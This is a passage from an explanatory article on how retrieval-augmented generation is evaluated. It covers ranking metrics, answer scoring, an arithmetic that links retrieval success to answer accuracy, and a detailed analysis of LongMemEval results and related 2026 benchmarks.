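# Retrieval metrics and answer accuracy in retrieval-augmented generation

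## How a retrieval-augmented system works and how it is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. A search component finds passages that seem relevant to the question, and software copies them into the model's prompt. According to Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Meta AI introduced the method in 2020. Without retraining, the collection can give the model information that its training data lacks, such as a firm's private files or documents published after that data was collected.

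The *retriever* ranks stored passages for a question, and the *reader* is the language model that writes the answer from them. The *context* is the retrieved text that enters the reader's prompt. A developer can score either the retriever's ranking or the reader's answer. Scoring answers takes more computation, as Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues point out in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), because the reader has to generate a new response whenever the context changes, even if only the order of the passages changes. So developers often tune retrievers on the ranking score and assume that better answers will follow.

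### From stored text to written answer

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts the documents into passages, often called chunks, short enough that several fit in one prompt. Chunk sizes vary. *SPARC-RAG* (2026) uses passages of 100 words for its Wikipedia questions, while *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) describes chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), each sharing 10% of its text with its neighbour. The overlap makes it less likely that a sentence needed for an answer will be cut in two.

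When a question arrives, the retriever compares it with every passage in the index. The older way of doing this is to match words, and the standard formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{n_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f}{k_1 c_d+f}\qquad\text{with}\qquad c_d=b\,\frac{|d|}{L}+(1-b)$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, $n_t$ the number that contain the word $t$, $f$ the count of $t$ in the passage, and $c_d$ a correction for length, in which $|d|$ is the passage's length and $L$ the average length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. "The" occurs almost everywhere and adds almost nothing to the score, while a surname that occurs in only three passages adds a lot. The fraction grows with each repetition of a word, but by less each time. With $k_1=1.5$ and a passage of average length,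 it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten, and it always stays below 2.5. The parameter $b$, usually 0.75, controls the penalty for long passages, which contain more words of every kind.

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and turns the question into another. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, and the retriever ranks passages by how nearly their vectors point in the same direction as the question's, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

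$$\mathrm{sim}(\vec q,\vec d)=\frac{\vec q\cdot\vec d}{\lVert\vec q\rVert\,\lVert\vec d\rVert}$$

Dense retrieval can match "When does my lease run out?" with "the tenancy ends in June", a pair BM25 would score at zero because they share no words. BM25 does better where the exact string matters, as with a part number. Many systems run both searches and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval.

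A reranker may then reorder the best candidates. It is typically a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together as a single input. A cross-encoder scores relevance more accurately than comparing two precomputed vectors does, but it is far too slow to run on a whole collection. In a sample pipeline for students in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the search returns 200 candidates, the reranker sorts them, and the top 8 go to the reader. The number passed on is $k$, and most retrieval metrics include it in their names. For example, recall@5 is recall over the first five results.

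Finally, the system joins the top $k$ passages, adds the question, and gives both to the reader, which generates an answer. Instructions to the reader differ between experiments. Trappolini and colleagues instruct theirs to use only the supplied documents and to return a fixed refusal if none contains the answer. Other designs also let the reader use what it learned in training, so it can answer correctly without relying on the retrieved passages.

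A chat assistant's long-term memory can work the same way, with past conversations as the collection. *LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of memory, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and reading. The stored item may be a whole session, a single exchange, or a fact that a model has extracted from the conversation. *KITE* (2026) compares dense, BM25 and hybrid retrieval over one fixed store of conversational memories. *PERSIST* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to spoken conversation, where the retriever also has to match who was speaking and when. Its test pools hold 4,331 records on average, and only one or a few of them answer a question such as "When did I originally plan to leave?"

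### Scoring the ranked list

Scoring a ranking requires first deciding which passages it should contain. A person or a model does this by assigning each passage a *relevance label*, which indicates whether the passage counts as evidence for a question. Passages with a positive label are *evidence passages*. Every formula below takes the labels as given.

Write $E$ for the set of a question's evidence passages and $R_k$ for the first $k$ results. Precision is the share of the results that are evidence, and recall is the share of the evidence that is among the results:

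$$\mathrm{Precision@}k=\frac{|E\cap R_k|}{k}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Recall@}k=\frac{|E\cap R_k|}{|E|}$$

Trappolini and colleagues remark that recall means little in web search, where thousands of pages may be relevant and nobody wants them all. Recall makes sense for RAG and memory tests, where a question usually has only a handful of labelled passages. Having so few passages limits the maximum precision, however. With three evidence passages and $k=10$, no retriever can score above 0.3.

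Two stricter or looser relatives of recall take only the values 0 and 1 for each question:

$$\text{Any-evidence recall@}k=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } E\cap R_k\neq\varnothing\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{All-evidence recall@}k=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } E\subseteq R_k\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Papers use different names for these metrics. Any-evidence recall is often called hit rate, and Trappolini and colleagues call it HITS. Lin and colleagues report all-evidence recall as "all-support EM@k", where EM stands for exact match, a term that more often refers to a way of scoring answers.

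For any question with evidence, all-evidence recall is at most equal to recall, which is at most equal to any-evidence recall. The three are equal when there is only one evidence passage. When there are several, retrievers with the same mean recall can differ in all-evidence recall. Suppose every question needs two passages. One retriever always finds one of the two, and another finds both for half the questions and neither for the rest. Both have a mean recall of 0.5, but all-evidence recall is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the reader cannot answer without both passages, it can answer questions only with the second retriever.

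None of these measures depends on order within the first $k$. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does. It takes the rank of the first evidence passage for each question, inverts it, and averages over the set of questions $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

Everything after the first hit is irrelevant to MRR. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) counts every evidence passage, with more credit the higher it stands. It starts from a sum in which $rel_i$ is the relevance of the result at rank $i$, and then divides by the same sum for an ideal ranking, so that the score runs from 0 to 1:

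$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

The relevance values may be grades, say from 0 to 3. Some versions, including van Duijn and colleagues' version, replace $rel_i$ with $2^{rel_i}-1$ to increase the differences between grades. The two versions give the same result with yes-or-no labels.

If a question has three evidence passages and a retriever places them at ranks 2, 5 and 9, two of the three are in the top five, so recall@5 is 2/3. The discounted gain at 5 is $1/\log_2 3+1/\log_2 6=0.631+0.387=1.018$. An ideal ranking would place the evidence at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a gain of $1+0.631+0.5=2.131$. Dividing the actual gain by the ideal gain gives a normalized gain of 0.48. Extending the list to ten includes the passage at rank 9, which adds $1/\log_2 10=0.301$ to the actual gain and raises the normalized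 gain to 0.62.

| Measure | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1 |
| Any-evidence recall | 1 | 1 |
| All-evidence recall | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NDCG | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The same ranking, cut off at five passages, scores anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the measure. With a cutoff of ten, the reader receives all the evidence needed, but NDCG is only 0.62 because the evidence is low in the list. Moving the first evidence passage from rank 2 to rank 1 would raise NDCG@5 from 0.48 to 0.65, even though the reader would receive the same five passages.

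Implementations of NDCG differ in how they build the ideal ranking, which can make scores from different papers hard to compare. The ideal ranking above contains all three evidence passages, including the one that the retriever left outside the top five. Some implementations instead build the ideal by sorting only the results that the retriever returned. For the top five here, that ideal would contain two evidence passages, and NDCG@5 would be 0.62 instead of 0.48.

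The discount reflects that a document further down the results is worth less to users because they are less likely to look at it. Järvelin and Kekäläinen gave this reasoning when they set out the measure in 2002, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (IR is information retrieval). They thought dividing by the rank was too steep, since some users do keep reading, so they divided by the logarithm of the rank. With base 2, a document at rank 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value.

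They also let the base of the logarithm vary to reflect the searcher's patience, and applied no discount at ranks below the base. With base 2, ranks 1 and 2 therefore get full credit, and the example's NDCG would be 0.54 at 5 and 0.66 at 10. They suggest base 10 for a searcher likely to examine the first ten results. All ten ranks would then count in full, and the example's NDCG would equal its recall, 0.67 at 5 and 1 at 10.

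A language model is arguably closer to that patient searcher, since all $k$ passages enter its prompt together. Trappolini and colleagues make this one of their main objections to using NDCG for RAG. A passage's position in the prompt can affect how well the model uses it, but the effect need not be a steady decline from first to last.

### Scoring the answer

For short factual answers the simplest test is exact match: 1 if the answer is the same string as a reference answer, usually after software has removed capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and $R$ the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

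$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Exact match and F1 are easy to compute, but they fail in predictable ways. Suppose the reference answer is "12 March 2019". A reader that answers "They signed the lease on 12 March 2019" is right, but it fails exact match and, after "the" is removed, gets $P=3/7$, $R=1$ and an F1 of 0.60. A reader that answers "12 March 2018" is wrong but gets a higher F1 of 0.67. Trappolini and colleagues regard word-overlap measures in general as weak estimators of answer quality.

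Many recent evaluations use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the reader's answer and written grading rules. *LongMemEval* uses a judge because correct answers can take many forms, and reports over 97% agreement between its judge and human experts. *Answer accuracy* is then the share of questions whose answers the judge marks correct.

The grading rules matter as much as the judge. Lin and colleagues have their judge grade each answer as correct, partial or incorrect, but count only correct answers, so an answer with half the requested facts scores the same as a fabrication. Trappolini and colleagues separate wrong answers from refusals. They also count an answer as correct only if the context held at least one relevant passage, so a reader that answers correctly from its training alone gets no credit. This rule makes the answer score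 depend on retrieval. Under a looser rule, the answer score could diverge further from the retrieval score.

Long answers need something else, because a report of several paragraphs is rarely just right or wrong. Assessors list the *nuggets*, the atomic facts that a complete answer should contain, and a person or a model checks which of them the answer includes:

$$\text{Nugget coverage}=\frac{\text{nuggets present in the answer}}{\text{nuggets on the list}}$$

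Coverage is the share of nuggets that an answer includes, so an answer with six of eight scores 0.75. It is in effect recall for facts and, like recall, it does not fall when errors or padding are added unless the evaluators penalise them separately. Faithfulness, another common score, is the share of an answer's claims that the context supports. A wrong answer can still have perfect faithfulness if the retriever supplied a wrong or outdated passage and the reader repeated it accurately.

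Ranking scores and answer scores measure different events, and van Duijn and colleagues note that retrieval can succeed when answering fails, and vice versa. A reader may guess correctly from irrelevant passages or fail to use perfect evidence. For this reason, *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) treats evidence recall and answer F1 as separate outcomes and does not count a gain in recall as a gain in F1.

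In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026) tested a new retrieval method on 108 questions about human-written conversations that required combining several dialogue turns. Recall rose from 0.526 to 0.575 among 60 candidate turns, and from 0.349 to 0.379 in the ten turns that reached the reader. A paired comparison of the answers did not establish any gain in correctness. The extra evidence may still have helped, because with so few questions and a rise of only three points in the final context, the comparison could easily have missed a small improvement.

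## How retrieval success turns into answer accuracy: the arithmetic and the LongMemEval results

In Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko's test, recall rose without a measurable gain in correct answers. A short formula shows how that can happen. Count retrieval for each question as either a success or a failure. Every correct answer then follows a success or a failure, so

$$\text{accuracy}=h\,a_1+(1-h)\,a_0$$

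where $h$ is the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds, $a_1$ is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $a_0$ is its accuracy on the rest. This is only a way of counting, so it holds for any retriever, any reader and any definition of success. In practice $a_0$ is rarely zero, because readers can answer some questions without the full evidence.

If $a_1$ and $a_0$ stay the same, each extra point of $h$ adds $a_1-a_0$ points of accuracy. Anyone who tunes a retriever on recall alone is betting that they do stay the same. But a new retriever also changes the rest of the context, for instance by bringing in more distractors (passages on the right subject that lack the answer). Here is an invented case in which the bet fails:

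| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success, $h$ | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy after success, $a_1$ | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy after failure, $a_0$ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Correct after success, $h\,a_1$ | 0.595 | 0.577 |
| Correct after failure, $(1-h)\,a_0$ | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Answer accuracy | 0.655 | 0.610 |

B finds the evidence for eight more questions in every hundred, and the reader still gets four or five fewer right. The difference in accuracy splits into three parts:

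$$\Delta\text{accuracy}=(h_B-h_A)(a_{1A}-a_{0A})+h_B(a_{1B}-a_{1A})+(1-h_B)(a_{0B}-a_{0A})$$

The extra retrieval successes add $0.08\times0.65=0.052$ to accuracy. Less accurate answers subtract $0.78\times0.11=0.086$ when retrieval succeeds and $0.22\times0.05=0.011$ when it fails, for a net loss of 0.045. Using B as the baseline changes the split slightly, to +0.047, −0.077 and −0.015, but the total is the same. With $a_0$ at 0.15, B would need an $a_1$ of about 0.80 to match A.

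$a_1$ can also fall even if the contexts didn't get worse. Suppose another retriever succeeds wherever A does and also on eight harder questions per hundred that the reader used to get wrong. If the reader now gets four of those eight right and its other answers don't change, accuracy rises by four points. Yet $a_1$ falls from 0.85 to 0.81, because the successes now include harder questions. To tell whether worse contexts or harder questions lowered $a_1$, an evaluator has to compare answers on the questions where both retrievers succeeded.

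### What counts as a success

The formula treats retrieval for each question as either a success or a failure, so mean recall doesn't fit it directly. Any-evidence recall and all-evidence recall do, but they can give very different values of $h$ for the same system.

*MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) reports both for three retrievers on LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of the LongMemEval memory benchmark. The retrievers are BM25, a hybrid of BM25 with dense retrieval, and the paper's own system, also called MGMem, which indexes conversations by recurring mentions of people, places and things. GPT-4o-mini was the reader. The table covers 133 multi-session questions, which combine facts from several conversations, and 133 temporal questions, which involve dates. Coverage is measured over the top five results, and $a_0$ is calculated from the other published percentages.

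| Questions | Retriever | Any-evidence recall | All-evidence recall, $h$ | $a_1$ | $a_0$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-session | MGMem | 0.985 | 0.654 | 0.736 | 0.217 | 0.556 |
| Multi-session | BM25 | 0.970 | 0.662 | 0.830 | 0.133 | 0.594 |
| Multi-session | Hybrid | 0.985 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.138 | 0.654 |
| Temporal | MGMem | 0.917 | 0.684 | 0.769 | 0.286 | 0.617 |
| Temporal | BM25 | 0.947 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.367 | 0.677 |
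| Temporal | Hybrid | 0.962 | 0.774 | 0.689 | 0.333 | 0.609 |

The choice of recall measure affects whether errors are attributed to retrieval or to the reader. With MGMem, the reader answered 59 of the 133 multi-session questions incorrectly. By all-evidence recall, 36 of those errors followed incomplete retrieval and 23 followed complete retrieval. By any-evidence recall, retrieval failed on only two questions, so at least 57 of the 59 errors would be attributed to the reader. All-evidence recall is the more sensible choice for questions that combine information from several conversations.

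*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a follow-up benchmark for agents' memory, sorts errors by a rule that seems closer to any-evidence recall. Annotators count a wrong answer as a reading error if the returned context includes any record relevant to the answer. Its share of reading errors is therefore hard to compare with a share based on complete evidence.

Even all-evidence recall does not fully determine answer accuracy. On the temporal questions, BM25 and the hybrid each found all the evidence for 103 questions, but the reader answered 79 of these correctly with BM25 and 71 with the hybrid. Huang and colleagues warn that these may not be the same 103 questions, and that the overall gap of nine answers in 133 could be chance. On the multi-session questions, the hybrid's lead over BM25 comes from retrieval. Its higher $h$ adds 8.4 points of accuracy, while slightly worse reading subtracts about 2.5.

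### How LongMemEval works

*LongMemEval*, which Di Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, reports both retrieval and answer scores for a dozen index designs. Its benchmark has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Some ask for a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned in one session, or for a suggestion that fits the user's preferences. Others require combining several sessions, reasoning about dates, or noticing that a fact has changed. Thirty have a false premise, such as a fish tank that the user never mentioned, and the correct response is to point that out.

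Language models drafted the questions from invented descriptions of users' lives, and human experts filtered and rewrote them, keeping about 5% of the drafts. The experts then broke each answer into evidence statements. For each statement, two models simulated a chat session in which the user mentions the fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. Annotators edited about 70% of these sessions. Answering a question can require evidence from up to six sessions.

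Software then mixes the evidence sessions with unrelated ones, half from other simulated users and half from two public chat collections. For each question, LongMemEval-S has around 50 sessions of history, totaling about 115,000 tokens, and LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions, totaling about 1.5 million tokens.

The benchmark's makers planted the evidence, so they know where it is. According to a copy of the benchmark's documentation on ecosyste.ms, the data has relevance labels for each question's evidence sessions and for the individual turns that contain the evidence. Filler can still interfere with the answers, so the maintainers released a cleaned version of the histories in September 2025. Scores from before and after that release may not be strictly comparable.

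The judge is GPT-4o, with different instructions for different question types. It accepts a count of days that is off by one. If a fact has changed, the response may mention the old value as long as it gives the new one as the answer. For most other questions, the judge marks a response wrong if it contains only part of the required information. Its agreement with human experts was lowest, at 90%, on preference questions and on questions with a false premise.

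### Recall and accuracy across index designs

The main experiment uses the long history and Stella V5, a dense retriever with 1.5 billion parameters. The readers are three models from 2024: GPT-4o and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each reader receives the top 5 or top 10 results, takes notes on them, and then answers from the notes.

What varies is the index. Each stored item has a *value*, the text that the reader receives, and a *key*, the text that the retriever searches. The value is either a whole session or one round, meaning one user message and the assistant's reply. The key can be the value itself, a model's condensed version of it (a summary, keyphrases, or a list of facts about the user), or both together. These are the results for single rounds, with the retrieval scores and each reader's accuracy at 5 and at 10 items:

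| Key | Items | Recall | NDCG | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round text | 5 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.518 |
| Round text | 10 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Facts | 5 | 0.530 | 0.411 | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.510 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.654 | 0.449 | 0.664 | 0.610 | 0.534 |
| Keyphrases | 5 | 0.282 | 0.159 | 0.425 | 0.404 | 0.378 |
| Keyphrases | 10 | 0.392 | 0.303 | 0.489 | 0.450 | 0.432 |
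| Text + facts | 5 | 0.644 | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.638 | 0.566 |
| Text + facts | 10 | 0.784 | 0.536 | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.572 |
| Text + keyphrases | 5 | 0.478 | 0.359 | 0.541 | 0.538 | 0.472 |
| Text + keyphrases | 10 | 0.636 | 0.410 | 0.652 | 0.620 | 0.524 |

Ranking the five designs by recall@5 gives the same order as ranking them by answer accuracy with five items, for all three readers. With ten items, the recall and accuracy rankings also match for GPT-4o, but two neighbouring designs are swapped for Llama 70B and there is a tie for Llama 8B. Two random orderings of five designs would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching.

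The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks. Keyphrases alone are so weak a design that they would rank last on any measure. The middle three designs are within two points of each other in GPT-4o's accuracy at ten items, and with 500 questions the standard error of each figure is also about two points. The table does show that, with the same retriever and the same kind of stored text, large differences in recall came with large differences in accuracy.

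NDCG gives the same order but is unlikely to add much, because the software sorts the retrieved items by date before passing them to the reader. The retriever's ranking therefore affects only which items the reader receives.

With whole sessions as values, recall and accuracy no longer move together so neatly:

| Key | Items | Recall | NDCG | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
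| Session text | 5 | 0.706 | 0.617 | 0.670 | 0.592 | 0.524 |
| Session text | 10 | 0.783 | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.570 | 0.464 |
| Summary | 5 | 0.572 | 0.448 | 0.554 | 0.498 | 0.444 |
| Summary | 10 | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.252 | 0.512 | 0.216 |
| Facts | 5 | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.644 | 0.544 | 0.470 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.512 | 0.550 | 0.404 |
| Keyphrases | 5 | 0.482 | 0.375 | 0.618 | 0.440 | 0.388 |
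| Keyphrases | 10 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.498 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| Text + summary | 5 | 0.689 | 0.608 | 0.658 | 0.568 | 0.518 |
| Text + summary | 10 | 0.749 | 0.624 | 0.666 | 0.560 | 0.494 |
| Text + facts | 5 | 0.732 | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.588 | 0.530 |
| Text + facts | 10 | 0.862 | 0.652 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.490 |
| Text + keyphrases | 5 | 0.710 | 0.587 | 0.665 | 0.590 | 0.526 |
| Text + keyphrases | 10 | 0.768 | 0.602 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.508 |

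In the first two rows, which use plain session text, going from five sessions to ten raises recall from 0.706 to 0.783. GPT-4o's accuracy barely rises, Llama 70B's falls by two points, and Llama 8B's falls from 0.524 to 0.464. Even if the questions that gained evidence are harder, that can't explain a drop in total accuracy. The top ten sessions include the top five, so no question lost evidence. Llama 8B must have got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the shorter context.

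Length is the likely reason. A session in the long history averages about 3,000 tokens, so ten sessions total roughly 30,000. In a separate comparison in *LongMemEval*, Llama 8B's accuracy fell sharply beyond about 3,000 retrieved tokens, while GPT-4o's was still rising past 20,000. Llama 8B did worse with ten sessions than with five in six of the seven session designs. Rounds are much shorter, and it did better with ten rounds than with five in all five round designs.

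### Why round recall and session recall are not comparable

With facts added to the keys, recall@10 is 0.862 for sessions and 0.784 for rounds. But when ten items are retrieved, every reader is less accurate with sessions than with rounds: 0.700 against 0.720 for GPT-4o, 0.584 against 0.682 for Llama 70B, and 0.490 against 0.572 for Llama 8B. The two recall figures measure different tasks, so these results don't show that better retrieval leads to worse answers.

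The retriever has to find the right conversation among 500 when it searches by session, and the right exchange among all the exchanges in those conversations when it searches by round. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) describes a LongMemEval-S history with 479 turns in 45 sessions, or about five rounds per session. At that rate, the 500-session history would have around 2,500 rounds. Ten randomly chosen sessions would cover 2% of the candidates, and ten random rounds only 0.4%. The labels also differ, because two evidence turns in the same session are one target at the session level and may be two at the round level.

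A session hit also gives the reader more text to search through. Huang and colleagues show this tradeoff on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. Retrieving whole sessions instead of short episodes split by topic raised any-evidence recall@5 from 0.809 to 0.896, but it also increased the text in the top five results from 736 words to 3,200.

A fairer comparison fixes the number of tokens and lets the number of items vary. When *LongMemEval* does this, rounds clearly beat sessions with GPT-4o as the reader and perform about the same with Llama 8B. When the number of items is fixed at five instead, GPT-4o is more accurate with sessions (0.714) than with rounds (0.657), presumably because five rounds contain so little text that much of the evidence is missing.

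### Where the errors occur

For its best design, rounds with facts added to the keys and ten items retrieved, *LongMemEval* also sorts every question by whether retrieval and the answer were correct. That gives real values for the formula:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval correct, answer correct | 64.0% | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Retrieval correct, answer wrong | 13.2% | 14.6% | 24.6% |
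| Retrieval wrong, answer wrong | 14.8% | 17.2% | 18.8% |
| Retrieval wrong, answer correct | 8.0% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| $h$ | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| $a_1$ | 0.829 | 0.811 | 0.681 |
| $a_0$ | 0.351 | 0.246 | 0.175 |

The paper's text gives 15–19% as the share of questions with correct retrieval but a wrong answer, while its chart gives 13.2%, 14.6% and 24.6% for the three readers. The chart is almost certainly right, because all three readers used the same retrieval results and the chart's labels give the same share of questions with correct retrieval, 77.2%, for each. The range in the text matches the chart's figures for questions where both retrieval and the answer were wrong, so the authors probably read the wrong slice. By the chart's figures, close to half of all errors happened after retrieval had succeeded, and for Llama 8B it was more than half.

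About 90% of correct answers followed correct retrieval. The paper takes this as a sign of the benchmark's quality, since readers could rarely answer without the evidence. Most of the remaining 10% were questions about facts that had changed. The retriever had found the new fact, which was all the reader needed, but missed the old one, which the labels also require. So $a_0$ partly reflects how strict the labels are, and GPT-4o's 0.351 is not a rate of lucky guesses.

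Since $h$ is the same in all three columns, the readers differ only in $a_1$ and $a_0$, and no retrieval metric could have predicted the differences in their accuracy. GPT-4o beats Llama 8B by 15.4 points, of which 11.4 come from questions with correct retrieval.

The values also suggest why recall was such a good guide to accuracy among the round designs. For GPT-4o, $a_1-a_0$ is 0.478, so the 0.092 increase in recall@10 from adding facts to the round keys should raise accuracy by about 4.4 points. The actual gain was 5.0 points. For Llama 70B, the predicted gain is 5.2 points and the actual gain was 5.8. For Llama 8B, the predicted gain is 4.7 points and the actual gain was 3.8. These predictions treat the table's recall as $h$, which is only roughly true, but the results are consistent with $a_1$ and $a_0$ hardly changing between the two designs.

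With perfect retrieval and these values of $a_1$, GPT-4o would score 0.829. It scored 0.924 in the gold-evidence condition, where the reader gets only the labelled evidence sessions. Llama 70B scored 0.848 and Llama 8B 0.756, also above their $a_1$. Some of the loss after successful retrieval therefore seems to come from the text surrounding the evidence. The comparison is loose, because the gold-evidence test uses whole sessions and covers all the questions. Even with gold evidence, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.822 to 0.924 depending on how the prompt laid out the sessions and whether the model took notes first.

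*MemTrace* (2026) ran a more direct test on 13 memory systems. It collected the questions that each system had failed even though a retriever could reach the evidence session, and gave the evidence straight to the reader, GPT-4o-mini. The reader answered 80% to 84% of them correctly, so in most of these failures the evidence had either not made it into the context or had arrived in a form that the reader couldn't use.

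### Three retrievers, and some numbers to treat with care

*LongMemEval* also compares Stella with BM25 and with Contriever, another dense retriever. It appears to report only retrieval scores for this comparison:

| Key | Retriever | Sessions: recall@10 | Sessions: NDCG@10 | Rounds: recall@10 | Rounds: NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | BM25 | 0.710 | 0.540 | 0.538 | 0.372 |
| Text | Contriever | 0.823 | 0.663 | 0.747 | 0.495 |
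| Text | Stella | 0.794 | 0.615 | 0.784 | 0.528 |
| Text + facts | BM25 | 0.757 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.473 |
| Text + facts | Contriever | 0.862 | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| Text + facts | Stella | 0.862 | 0.552 | 0.784 | 0.536 |

BM25 is well behind both dense retrievers, especially on rounds. Without answers generated from the same contexts, we can't tell how much that gap would affect answer accuracy. The close agreement between recall and accuracy in the round designs came from a single retriever with different keys, and it may not hold when the retriever changes. In Huang and colleagues' results on LongMemEval-S, overall answer accuracy was 74.6% with BM25, 73.8% with the hybrid and 67.6% with dense retrieval. Their dense retriever used a small, older encoder, so these results provide little evidence about Stella, but they show that BM25's rank depends heavily on which retrievers it is compared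 with.

Some of the benchmark's published figures look wrong. With summary keys on sessions, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 0.554 with five retrieved items to 0.252 with ten, although recall rises. Llama 8B's accuracy falls from 0.444 to 0.216 with the same keys, while Llama 70B's improves slightly. The key affects only which sessions the retriever finds, and the reader gets ordinary session text in every row, so it is hard to see why ten sessions would lower GPT-4o's accuracy so much with summary keys but do no harm when the session text is the key. GPT-4o's drops of 12 and 13 points with keyphrase and fact keys are suspicious for the same reason. The conference paper and the preprint both report these values. Until someone reproduces them, they are poor evidence that extra context hurts strong readers.

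Stella's scores also differ between the main results and the retriever comparison. For plain round text, recall@10 is 0.692 in the main results and 0.784 in the comparison. For sessions with added facts, NDCG@10 is 0.652 in the main results and 0.552 in the comparison. The difference for rounds matters because adding facts to the keys raises recall@10 by nine points in the main results but not at all in the comparison. If the comparison were right, GPT-4o's five-point gain in accuracy would have come with no gain in recall@10. The main results are more plausible because their recall tracks accuracy well, but the benefit of added facts is worth measuring again before relying on it.

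### Results with readers from 2026

Chanhnourack, who makes a commercial memory product, tested its retrieval on LongMemEval-S with GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader. In the baseline, the reader received at most ten sessions per question. These included all the labelled sessions for 466 of the 500 questions. The reader correctly answered 443 of those 466 and 11 of the other 34, so $h$ is 0.932, $a_1$ is 0.951, $a_0$ is 0.324, and accuracy is 0.908.

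Compared with GPT-4o in 2024, $a_1$ is much higher and $a_0$ is about the same. The new reader can't explain the whole change, because the histories are also a tenth as long and the retrieval differs. The gap between $a_1$ and $a_0$ has grown from 0.48 to 0.63, so a point of retrieval success corresponded to a larger gain in answer accuracy in this test than before. Errors after complete retrieval fell to 4.6% of all questions but still made up half of the errors (23 of 46).

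A second run gave the same reader up to 16 sessions, along with a mechanically extracted index of the evidence and instructions for using it. The number of questions with complete evidence rose to 491, and correct answers rose from 454 to 474. By the formula, the gain in $h$ alone should add 3.1 points of accuracy, but accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Of the 23 questions that the reader newly answered correctly, 18 were among the 34 that had incomplete evidence in the baseline.

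This run also gives some evidence on whether longer contexts still reduce accuracy. For the 466 questions that already had complete evidence, the extra sessions added text but no new labelled evidence, and correct answers went from 443 to 445. Llama 8B lost accuracy when given extra sessions, but that didn't happen here, though the index and instructions may have offset some of the harm. The results also favor the product because its maker developed it on these same 500 questions, and each setup was run only once.

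Weaker readers can score much lower even when retrieval is identical. With earlier versions of the instructions and the same packets of up to 16 sessions, Chanhnourack reports scores from 93 out of 500 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, to 479 for Claude Opus. The four best models were within 14 questions of each other. The packets contained complete evidence for about 98% of the questions that have an answer. Nemotron answered 27% correctly in the quarter of questions with the smallest packets and 15% in the quarter with the largest, though larger packets may go with harder questions. Its low overall score may also partly reflect a fault in how the model was served.

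When retrieval on LongMemEval is nearly complete, few of the remaining errors come from retrieval. *LazyMem* (2026) retrieves 50 candidates and has a language model condense them for the reader. All-evidence recall at 50 was 0.98, and three annotators who traced each confirmed error to the first stage that failed found no retrieval misses. A larger condensing model cut errors from 15 to 7 by losing fewer details. On LoCoMo, where all-evidence recall at 50 was 0.89, retrieval accounted for 24 of the 60 errors with the smaller condensing model, and the reader accounted for another 24.

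## What counts as relevant: missing labels and labels that do not mark answer evidence

Every retrieval score is computed from relevance labels, so errors in the labels become errors in the score. Unlike LongMemEval, which plants its evidence, most test collections start from existing text, such as millions of web pages, which is too much to check every passage against every question. So assessors usually judge only the top results from a few retrievers, a method called pooling, and scoring software counts everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

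### Evidence that nobody labelled

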